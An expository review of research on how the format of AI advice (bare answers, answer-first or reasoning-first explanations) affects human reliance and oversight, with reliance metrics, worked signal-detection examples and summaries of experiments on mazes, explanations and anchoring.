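# How the presentation of AI advice changes how much people rely on it: bare answers, answers given first and written explanations

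## The formats compared and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision making, an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to adopt it. Doctors use such systems to diagnose patients, recruiters use them to sort applicants, and many people now use chatbots for everyday questions. A diagnostic tool may give only a single word, such as "malignant". A chatbot, which runs on a large language model (a program that generates text), may give its answer first and then a paragraph of reasons, or it may work through the problem first and give the answer in the last line.

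Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and medicine study whether the way AI advice is presented changes what people do with it. This matters because institutions count on people to catch the system's mistakes. As Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications. Oversight works only to the extent that people reject wrong recommendations. A format that makes people more willing to agree with the AI can weaken oversight even while it increases the number of correct decisions, and much of the difficulty in measuring reliance comes from separating these two effects.

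### Four ways to present one answer

In an example multiple-choice question, a shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. Is the final price (A) 4% higher than the original, (B) the same, (C) 4% lower or (D) 20% lower? The correct answer is C, though someone in a hurry might well pick B.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | C |
| Answer-first response | C. On a £100 coat the rise gives £120. A fifth of £120 is £24, so the cut leaves £96. |
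| Reasoning-first response | On a £100 coat the rise gives £120. A fifth of £120 is £24, so the cut leaves £96. The answer is C. |
| Reasoning with the answer withheld | On a £100 coat the rise gives £120. The cut then takes a fifth of £120, which is more than the rise added. |

A reader given a bare answer can check the letter only against their own attempt at the problem. The answer-first and reasoning-first responses contain the same working, so if people accept one more often than the other, the order is the likely cause. When the system withholds the answer, the reader has to work out the last step themselves.

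Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a format called "Implicit Answer", which withholds the model's answer. For logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, they instructed GPT-4o to argue for one of the five options without stating that option's text. For a second task, estimating how many beans a jar held, they deleted the final calculation from the model's working. Their comparison group saw the recommended answer with an explanation. Even when the answer is withheld, the argument still points to one option, which may be wrong.

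An explanation here means free text that the system offers in support of an answer. It may not describe how the system reached that answer. In an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Not All Trust is the Same*, the explanations were produced separately from the predictions they supported, although they were short lists of facts instead of prose. Participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with predictions from a simulated AI. The researchers fixed the predictions beforehand and made four of them wrong at random. A simple rule then picked the three facts about each student that best fitted the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

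### Generation order and display order

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasons can therefore influence the model's answer only if they come first, so the order of the two can affect how often the model is right.

The interface designer decides whether readers see the answer or the reasons first, and this order can differ from the order in which the model generated them. Many current systems generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before a final response that may well open with the answer. The interface can show the trace in full, show a summary of it or hide it behind a button. A reader may therefore see an answer-first response from a model that reasoned first. Software can also hold back an answer that the model generated first and display it below the reasons.

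An experiment can't separate the effect of the order in which a model writes its answer and reasons from the effect of the order in which people read them if it changes both at once. Suppose a model answers first and then explains in one condition, thinks before answering in the other, and participants see each output as written. If the second group makes better decisions, the model may have given better answers, people may have read the responses differently, or both. To isolate the effect on readers, the researcher has to keep the answers and reasons the same in every condition and change only the layout. Bo and colleagues came close to this on the jar task, where they withheld the answer by removing the last step of the ordinary advice. On the LSAT task, they used a separate prompt to generate a new argument, so the versions differed in wording as well as in whether they gave the answer.

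### Reliance is what people do

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as behaviour, meaning that a person either follows a recommendation or overrides it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance can differ from trust, since a person short of time may follow a system they distrust and a confident expert may override one they trust.

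Among the 298 people whom Spillner and colleagues analysed, reported trust correlated only weakly with the rate of agreement with the advice (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported lower trust but followed the advice about as often as everyone else. A format may therefore raise trust ratings without changing decisions, so questionnaire results cannot establish how it affects reliance.

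Measuring how people act on advice requires at least two numbers, the share of correct advice they accept ($a_c$) and the share of wrong advice they accept ($a_w$). *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, measured by $a_w$. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice, measured by $1-a_c$. The *error-catching rate*, $1-a_w$, is the share of wrong advice that a reviewer rejects. Computing it requires knowing which advice was wrong, so some review procedures insert test errors. *Discrimination* is how well a person tells correct advice from wrong, apart from their general readiness to accept advice.

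Researchers use these terms differently. Schoeffer and colleagues say a person over-relies on a system when their overall rate of accepting its advice exceeds its accuracy, such as accepting 80% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define over-reliance as siding with the AI in disagreements more often than a rational decision-maker would. They object that judging each acceptance by whether the advice was right leads to contradictory diagnoses. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the natural reading is that the person should have followed it more. Yet researchers who count mistakes item by item have often found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

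*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a related objection. It distinguishes reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy. If you can expect a system to outperform you, deferring to it is a sound strategy, even on occasions when the system is wrong. This seems a fair objection to blaming a reviewer for a single acceptance. It has less force when comparing formats, because the comparison measures how far a change of presentation moves $a_c$ and $a_w$ on the same items, not whether any one person chose reasonably.

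### Why one agreement figure misleads

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of all advice that people accept. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same agreement rate can accompany very different levels of accuracy, using an example of ten yes-or-no decisions. The AI gets seven right and three wrong, and the person accepts seven of the ten recommendations, an agreement rate of 70%. If those seven are the correct ones, the person's accuracy is 100%. If they include all three wrong ones and only four correct ones, it is 40%. Someone who couldn't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones would be 58% accurate on average.

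Final accuracy can also mislead, because a change that merely makes people accept more advice will raise it whenever the system is usually right. Even so, both final accuracy and agreement rates are common measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, selected because they tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported final accuracy and eight reported agreement rates. Eight reported how often people switched after seeing the advice, which, like agreement rates, doesn't account for whether the advice was correct. Thirteen reported over-reliance separately, but only eight reported under-reliance separately.

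Agreement also includes cases where a person had already reached the system's answer before seeing it, and so did not rely on it. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time. But the half of participants who recorded an answer before seeing the prediction changed their minds only 35% of the time when the prediction contradicted them. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define a person's level of reliance only over cases where the person and the AI disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same.

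### Judgement before the advice, or with the advice in view

To tell whether a participant disagreed with the advice, researchers need to know what the participant thought before seeing it. In a *two-step* (or sequential) design, the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. In a *one-step* (or concurrent) design, the participant sees the question and the advice together and answers once. Of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis counted 20 with two or more steps and four with one step, because a few used both.

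The two-step design lets a researcher exclude responses where the participant's first answer already matched the advice. Bo and colleagues excluded these and still kept 87% of their LSAT responses, because the questions were hard and first answers often differed from the advice. But the design changes the situation being measured. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that people in many workplaces never form a separate judgement before the AI's output appears, and that a person who has committed to an answer may anchor on it. Bo and colleagues defend the design for online experiments, arguing that paid participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to engage with the problem, which can inflate over-reliance.

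Spillner and colleagues randomly assigned people to one design or the other. They found significantly more over-reliance in the two-step group, although earlier work had suggested that answering first would reduce it. The result shows that acceptance rates from the two designs are not interchangeable, but a single experiment with imaginary stakes is too little evidence to conclude that answering first generally makes people more credulous.

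Measuring reliance over all questions can also make people seem able to tell correct advice from wrong advice when they are only using their own knowledge. For example, someone who gets 70% of two-option questions right without ever looking at the advice will match 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, provided the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest. If we count only the questions where the person's own answer differs from the advice, the same person accepts 0% of the correct advice and 0% of the wrong advice.

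Berger and colleagues estimate the disagreement-only rates even for experiments in which nobody gave a first answer. For each case, they take the share of an unaided group that disagreed with the AI, then use the answers of the group that saw the advice to estimate how much of that share switched to the AI's answer. This method gives averages, so it cannot show whether a particular person changed their mind. Pooling ten datasets of both designs, they found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time. When the contradicting advice was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

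### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each question has two options, and the rates cover all items. Under format A, people accept 70% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice. Under format B, they accept 80% of correct advice and 62% of wrong advice. A could be a bare answer and B an answer with an explanation, since explanations often raise acceptance. Does B help people judge the advice, or does it only make them more likely to accept it, right or wrong?

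Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out a faint signal from noise, separates these possibilities. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating correct advice as the signal and acceptance as the response. The measure of discrimination, also called sensitivity, is

$$d' = z(a_c) - z(a_w),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A person who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a $d'$ of zero. The companion measure of general readiness is the response bias, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(a_c)+z(a_w)]$, which is negative when a person leans towards accepting.

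For format A, $d' = 0.524 - 0 \approx 0.52$. For format B, $d' = 0.842 - 0.305 \approx 0.54$. The response bias moves from −0.26 to −0.57. Format B has mainly made people more willing to accept advice, and has hardly changed how well they distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. With 200 independent judgements of correct advice and 200 of wrong advice in each condition, the standard error of each $d'$ would be about 0.13, so an experiment of that size could not distinguish 0.52 from 0.54. The formula also assumes that the two underlying normal distributions have the same spread, and it fails when someone accepts all or none of the advice, because $z$ is then infinite. A common correction adds half a response to the count of acceptances and one to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction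 for a different detection task.

What the shift does to results depends on how often the AI is right. Call that proportion $p$. With two options, rejecting wrong advice always yields the correct answer, so the accuracy of person and AI together is

$$p\,a_c + (1-p)(1-a_w).$$

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 62% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 0.52 | 0.54 |
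| Team accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time | 68% | 75.8% |
| Errors caught per 1,000 items at that accuracy | 50 | 38 |
| Team accuracy when the AI is right 50% of the time | 60% | 59% |

Suppose the AI is right on 900 items out of 1,000, and moving from format A to format B leads the reviewer to accept 90 more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones. Team accuracy rises by nearly eight points, but the reviewer catches about a quarter fewer errors. An organisation that measured only team accuracy would adopt B without noticing this loss. The AI working alone would score 90%, well above the team's accuracy in either format. Under A, the reviewer overturns 270 correct answers while fixing only 50 wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a person improves on the AI only by overriding more wrong recommendations than correct ones.

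When the AI is right only half the time, the extra wrong acceptances outweigh the extra correct ones and B does slightly worse. The break-even accuracy lies where the gain $p\,\Delta_c$ equals the loss $(1-p)\,\Delta_w$, with $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_w$ standing for the rises in the two acceptance rates:

$$p^{*} = \frac{\Delta_w}{\Delta_c+\Delta_w} = \frac{0.12}{0.10+0.12} \approx 0.55.$$

Above 55% AI accuracy, format B raises team accuracy, although people are hardly any better at telling right from wrong.

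Berger and colleagues write team accuracy in a longer form that starts from the person's unaided accuracy, $p_H$, and uses the acceptance rates in disagreements, $H$ for correct advice and $F$ for wrong:

$$p_H\,p + p_H(1-p)(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p\,H.$$

The terms cover the cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start, where the person was right and resisted wrong advice, and where the person was wrong and took correct advice. The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. Setting $a_c = p_H + (1-p_H)H$ and $a_w = (1-p_H) + p_H F$ turns the short formula into the long one, so both give the same quantity from different data.

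Both versions hold the acceptance rates fixed while $p$ varies, but in practice the rates may change with $p$. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on weak ones. Many experiments also set the error rate artificially high to collect enough responses to wrong advice. Bo and colleagues, for example, gave correct and wrong LSAT advice equally often. Applying acceptance rates from such an experiment to a system that errs once in fifty answers is an extrapolation.

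### More options and unequal costs

With more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer. If $r$ is the chance that someone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer, the second term of the team-accuracy formula becomes $(1-p)(1-a_w)\,r$. If $r$ is the same under both formats, the break-even accuracy falls to $r\Delta_w/(\Delta_c+r\Delta_w)$. For $r=0.5$ that is 0.06/0.16, or about 38%. At an AI accuracy of 50%, format B would now win by two points (49.5% to 47.5%) instead of losing by one, although people using it would still accept 60 more wrong recommendations per 1,000 items. Bo and colleagues face the same complication in scoring their five-option questions. A participant who switches from one wrong answer to another on the AI's advice loses no marks, but Bo and colleagues count the switch as over-reliance because following the advice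 brought no improvement.

The formulas so far treat every wrong decision alike, but a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. Suppose accepting wrong advice does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. With two options, the break-even accuracy becomes $k\Delta_w/(\Delta_c+k\Delta_w)$, which rises with $k$. At 90% AI accuracy, format B leads to 90 extra correct acceptances and 12 extra wrong ones, so it does more harm than good once $k$ exceeds 7.5. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best response criterion in signal detection theory is the one that maximises the expected payoff. A reviewer may therefore be right to reject a good deal of correct advice if accepting wrong advice is harmful enough.

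Guo and colleagues include payoffs in their measure of reliance. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and weighs them perfectly. They then require this decision-maker to side with the AI in disagreements exactly as often as the real participants did. The payoff lost through that restriction is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The remaining gap between the restricted decision-maker's payoff and the participants' is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. They express both losses as fractions of the most that combining the person and the AI could add to the payoff of the better of the two alone. When the person and the AI are equally uninformative, a reliance level far from the ideal causes no loss, because every level earns the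 same payoff. The method needs an agreed payoff for each outcome and participants' first answers, which one-step experiments do not record.

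## Why the form of advice might change reliance

People might respond differently to a bare answer, an answer-first response and a reasoning-first response for four reasons. An explanation can make an answer easier to check, and people may check only when it is easy. Some explanations reveal a wrong answer to anyone who follows them, while others give the reader nothing to test. People may also agree more readily with any answer that comes with an explanation, and reading the answer first may affect how they interpret the rest. These accounts can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about the three formats.

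### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance as a choice between strategies. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or work to solve the problem or check the answer. People weigh the effort each strategy takes against its likely benefit, often without realizing it. On this view, people over-rely on AI when checking its answer doesn't seem worth the effort.

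The framework is verbal, but a simplified inequality captures the main idea. A person checks when

$$(1-q)\,s\,L > e,$$

where $q$ is how accurate the person believes the AI to be, $s$ is the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and $e$ is the effort of checking, in the same units as the loss. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 90% of the time, would spot half of its errors, and loses 10 by accepting one. The expected gain from checking is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5$, so a check that costs 0.8 is not worthwhile.

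An explanation that cuts the effort to 0.3 makes checking worthwhile, but it may also make the AI look more reliable. If believed accuracy rises above 94%, the gain from checking falls below the effort and the person stops checking again. At 98%, for example, the gain is 0.1. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can have the same effect by lowering $s$. If the reader would notice only one error in five, the gain at 90% believed accuracy is 0.2, which is also less than the effort. The inequality leaves out the risk that checking leads someone to reject a correct answer.

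Checking a bare answer means solving the problem, so this account predicts that people will check easy questions and accept the advice on hard ones. Adding an explanation should reduce over-reliance where following the reasons takes much less work than solving the problem, and should change little elsewhere. The order matters only if it changes the effort of checking. When the answer comes first, people can stop after reading it. If the reasons come first, they must read them or skip to the end, and those who read them have already done some of the work of checking when they reach the answer. The account therefore predicts slightly more checking when the reasons come first.

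Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four possible exits the start of a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

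The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 cells) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in hard ones (50 by 50) it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. This fits the framework, but the evidence that the benefit grows with difficulty is weaker than these results suggest. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated reduction in over-reliance was 0.92 in medium mazes (95% credible interval −0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 in hard ones (0.89 to 2.76). These intervals overlap widely, different people did the hard mazes, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

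The second study made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people saw the same kind of path written out beside the maze as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The written directions contained everything needed to find the error, but following them took a lot of work.

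In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants in that condition accepted a wrong suggestion. Over-reliance can therefore fall to zero when an error is obvious enough. However, a designer could not build this cue into a real system, because software that could detect where its path failed could avoid the error.

To vary the benefit of being right, the fourth study offered 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved correctly. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The fifth measured how much pay 76 people would give up to see an explanation. They chose repeatedly between 100 credits for working with the suggestion alone and a smaller, varying amount for working with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions.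 They also gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, although the first study had found no clear reduction in over-reliance in medium mazes.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from maze tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies using questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text, but stopped both early because the effects looked small. They suspect that even the longer passages, at five paragraphs, were too easy to skim. They may be right, but it is still unclear how well the account applies to written advice.

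### Whether the reasons allow a check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but you can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. By this standard, a justification that the AI produced after reaching its answer is as useful as a description of how it got there, as long as the reader can use it to check the answer.

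Suppose the AI answers the coat question wrongly, choosing B ("the same"), and gives this explanation: "On a £100 coat the rise gives £120. A fifth of £100 is £20, so the cut leaves £100." The mistake is in the second sentence, which takes a fifth of the old price instead of the new one. A reader can find it faster than they could solve the problem from scratch. Now suppose a diagnostic tool calls a mole malignant "because its border is irregular". To check this, the reader has to know whether irregular borders indicate cancer, how strongly, and whether this border counts as irregular, and the explanation doesn't include any of that information.

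Reasons that a reader can check may still not show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld point out that if a suggested path in a maze goes through a wall, that path is invalid, but another might still reach the same exit. A reader who finds a flaw may therefore reject a correct answer, or may have to solve the problem from the beginning and save no time. They also suggest that if the task were to find the nearest of three exits, drawing the path to one would not help much, because the reader would need to compare all three paths. Many multiple-choice questions are similar, since an argument for C may give the reader no way to judge B.

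Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The split is striking, although Fok and Weld could already see the published results when they classified the studies. They judged that written explanations allowed verification for trivia questions, but not for logic problems or stock prices.

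If reliance depends on whether readers can check the advice, they should catch a wrong bare answer only when they know or can work out the right one. Adding reasons they can check should lead them to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice, which means better discrimination. Reasons they can't check should not improve discrimination. Putting the answer before or after the same reasons should produce the same results, because readers can make the same check either way.

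An obvious difficulty is that people often want advice precisely because they lack the knowledge to check it. Fok and Weld accept that verification requires some knowledge of the task. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested how much this matters. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

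$$d = 1 - \frac{a-0.2}{0.8},$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five options. If 80% of people choose the same profession, for example, the score is 0.25.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong suggestions less often than people who saw none. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and it reversed on the hardest biographies. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and separate comparisons within the easy, medium and hard groups were not significant. The highlights showed which words had influenced the model, so the result may not apply to written arguments about the answer.

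Explanations seem to help with long problems that have a clear test of correctness, and to help less when the reader doesn't know what a correct answer would look like. This may explain the apparent conflict between the biography result and the maze studies, where explanations helped most on hard problems. A big maze is hard because the search is long, but anyone can tell whether a path crosses a wall, whereas someone reading an ambiguous biography has no firm standard for choosing between two plausible professions.

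*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 26 people thought aloud while using AI predictions. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the right outcome, thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong features, or had a sense of where such systems fail. Each of these reasons depended on their own beliefs. The participants were mostly highly educated and familiar with machine learning, so people in general may have fewer such beliefs.

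### Reasons as a cue

People may also respond to the presence of a reason without examining it. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the classic evidence. Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. They gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and big if the experimenter had more.

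| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones, a result that popular versions of the study often leave out. Langer and colleagues had predicted it, arguing that people start to think about what someone has said once agreeing takes effort. The groups were also small, and the jump from 60% to 93% was from nine people out of 15 to 14 out of 15. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Folkes found that compliance depended on which reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people paid some attention to the content.

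Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. It gave one group no explanations, another real ones, and a third "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but convey almost nothing, such as that the app needed the user's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Trust ratings were similar for placebic and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. Four out of ten people in each group given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

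If the text made no difference, a gap as large as zero versus four between two groups of ten would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic text also had some content, because it told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so they may have been responding to that claim. And because the salad was not a wrong answer, the experiment cannot show whether empty reasons increase over-reliance.

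Other experiments on poor explanations have had conflicting results. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an online experiment with 162 people, participants used an unreliable system on a task where its output was hard to judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and those who saw plausible but bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. The maze studies are also evidence against a simple cue effect, because written directions didn't increase acceptance of wrong suggestions. However, a long list of directions may be a weaker cue than a fluent paragraph, since people may take ease of reading as a sign that an argument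 is sound.

If reasons work as a cue, people should accept bare answers least often, and accept answer-first and reasoning-first responses equally often. Giving reasons should raise acceptance of correct and wrong advice alike, with little change in discrimination, as in the invented example of formats A and B, where $d'$ hardly changed. The photocopier study suggests that the effect should be strongest when people think little is at stake.

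### The verdict as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to the first value a person considers. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

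In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The true product is 40,320. Both groups had the same information in a different order, much like people who read the same response with either the answer or the reasoning first.

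These experiments concern numbers, though, which people can adjust part of the way, and there is no partial adjustment from "malignant" to "benign". For advice of that kind, the relevant idea is confirmation bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits what one already believes. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. Each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing. But those participants had held their views for a long time, whereas someone who has just read an AI's verdict may have no attachment to it.

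Research on the order of verbal information comes closer to AI text. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, described a person to some participants as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and read others the same list backwards. People formed a better impression when the favourable traits came first. But Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, found that later pieces of evidence tended to have more influence when people revised their judgement after each piece. None of this work tested a verdict followed by an argument for it.

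The account predicts that a bare answer from an AI will pull people towards it, even though it gives them no reasons to misread. An answer-first response should lead to more over-reliance than a reasoning-first response with the same text. In the faulty coat explanation, a reader who has already seen "B, the same" expects the working to end at £100 and may miss the mistake that gets it there. Someone who reads the working first starts without that expectation, but the advantage may be small because readers can usually tell where the reasoning is going well before the last line. The advantage should also be smaller in two-step experiments, where people commit to their own answer before they see any advice.

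### Results that would tell the accounts apart

All four accounts can explain why people would accept more correct advice, so that result does not show which account is right. The table lists comparisons on which the accounts differ and what each account predicts about the share of wrong advice people accept.

| Change in the experiment | Cost of checking | Verifiability | Reasons as a cue | Verdict as an anchor |
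|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add empty reasons to a bare answer | No change | No change | Rises | Little change |
| Add reasons with an error the reader can easily find | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls less if the verdict comes first |
| Move the verdict from the end to the start | Rises if readers stop early | No change | No change | Rises |
| Pay more for correct decisions | Falls | Falls only if readers are able to check | Falls if higher stakes make readers examine the reasons | Little change |

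To separate the effect of getting an explanation from the effect of its content, an experiment needs a group that sees explanations with no real content. Eiband and colleagues recommend this for the same reason that drug trials use placebos. If real explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice no more than empty ones do, people are probably not persuaded by the content.

Readers might over-rely on advice that gives the answer first because they skip the reasons to save effort, or because the answer anchors their judgment. Both explanations can predict this over-reliance, so swapping the order of answer and reasons doesn't by itself show which is right. If effort is the cause, the extra errors should come from people who stop reading after the answer, and reading times could identify them. If the answer acts as an anchor, people who read to the end should make the extra errors too.

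Offering people a larger bonus can show whether they miss errors in AI advice because they are unwilling to check it or because they are unable to. The bonus should reduce over-reliance among people who could have found an error but didn't bother to look. It should do little for people who lack the knowledge to recognise the error, however carefully they read.

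## Experiments comparing an answer alone with an answer plus explanation

### What a short answer does by itself

Even advice without reasons can have a large effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. Participants could decline any question by leaving it blank or writing "I don't know". Some could also get an answer from a language model, and the researchers chose details that the model was likely to get wrong.

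In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the second, which used stored answers from the same model instead of live ones, the rates were 44% and 3%. Participants in both experiments had to ask for the advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, and the rates were 35% and 1% when no money was at stake.

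This advice was slightly more than a bare answer. It was one or two sentences long, and the second sentence often added a detail that seemed to support the answer. One answer said a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* had finger waves and added that the style was popular in the 1930s, when the film is set. Nearly all of the 18 stored answers (three for each question) were wrong. One called the turtle green, which the researchers' own key accepts. Another described a football kit as white with dark blue trim, so a participant who copied only "white" would also have been marked correct.

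With no money at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one of the experiments, participants also rated their confidence, and the average rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Some participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last experiment, these stakes raised the share of right answers among people who saw the advice from 7% to 14%, and the share of questions they declined from 1% to 7%. Accuracy among people without the AI stayed the same. Some people could evidently resist the advice once they had a reason to, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. But the stakes were far from enough to undo the effect of the advice, since people without the AI declined 39% of the questions under the same payments.

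No participants in these experiments saw mostly correct advice, so the results cannot show whether people accept wrong answers more or less readily than right ones. None saw a longer explanation either. But if a sentence or two often makes people accept a wrong answer, an explanation has limited room to raise acceptance further.

### The same answer with a paragraph added

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared an almost bare answer with an answer-first response. They recruited 308 adults in the United States, who each answered eight two-option questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once.

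In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the short version of each answer was a single sentence. For example, one question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and the correct short version was "No, not more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil." The explained version began with the same sentence, then compared the two populations. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking GPT-4o why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. They then deleted the explanation to make the short version, so the two versions were otherwise identical.

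| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Discrimination, $d'$ | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% |

The last two columns follow from the agreement rates and the fact that Theta was right half the time. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when the answer was right (p = 0.002) and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Response bias moved from −0.61 to −0.86, which means people became more inclined to agree. Discrimination rose slightly, but chance could easily produce a rise that small in an experiment of this size.

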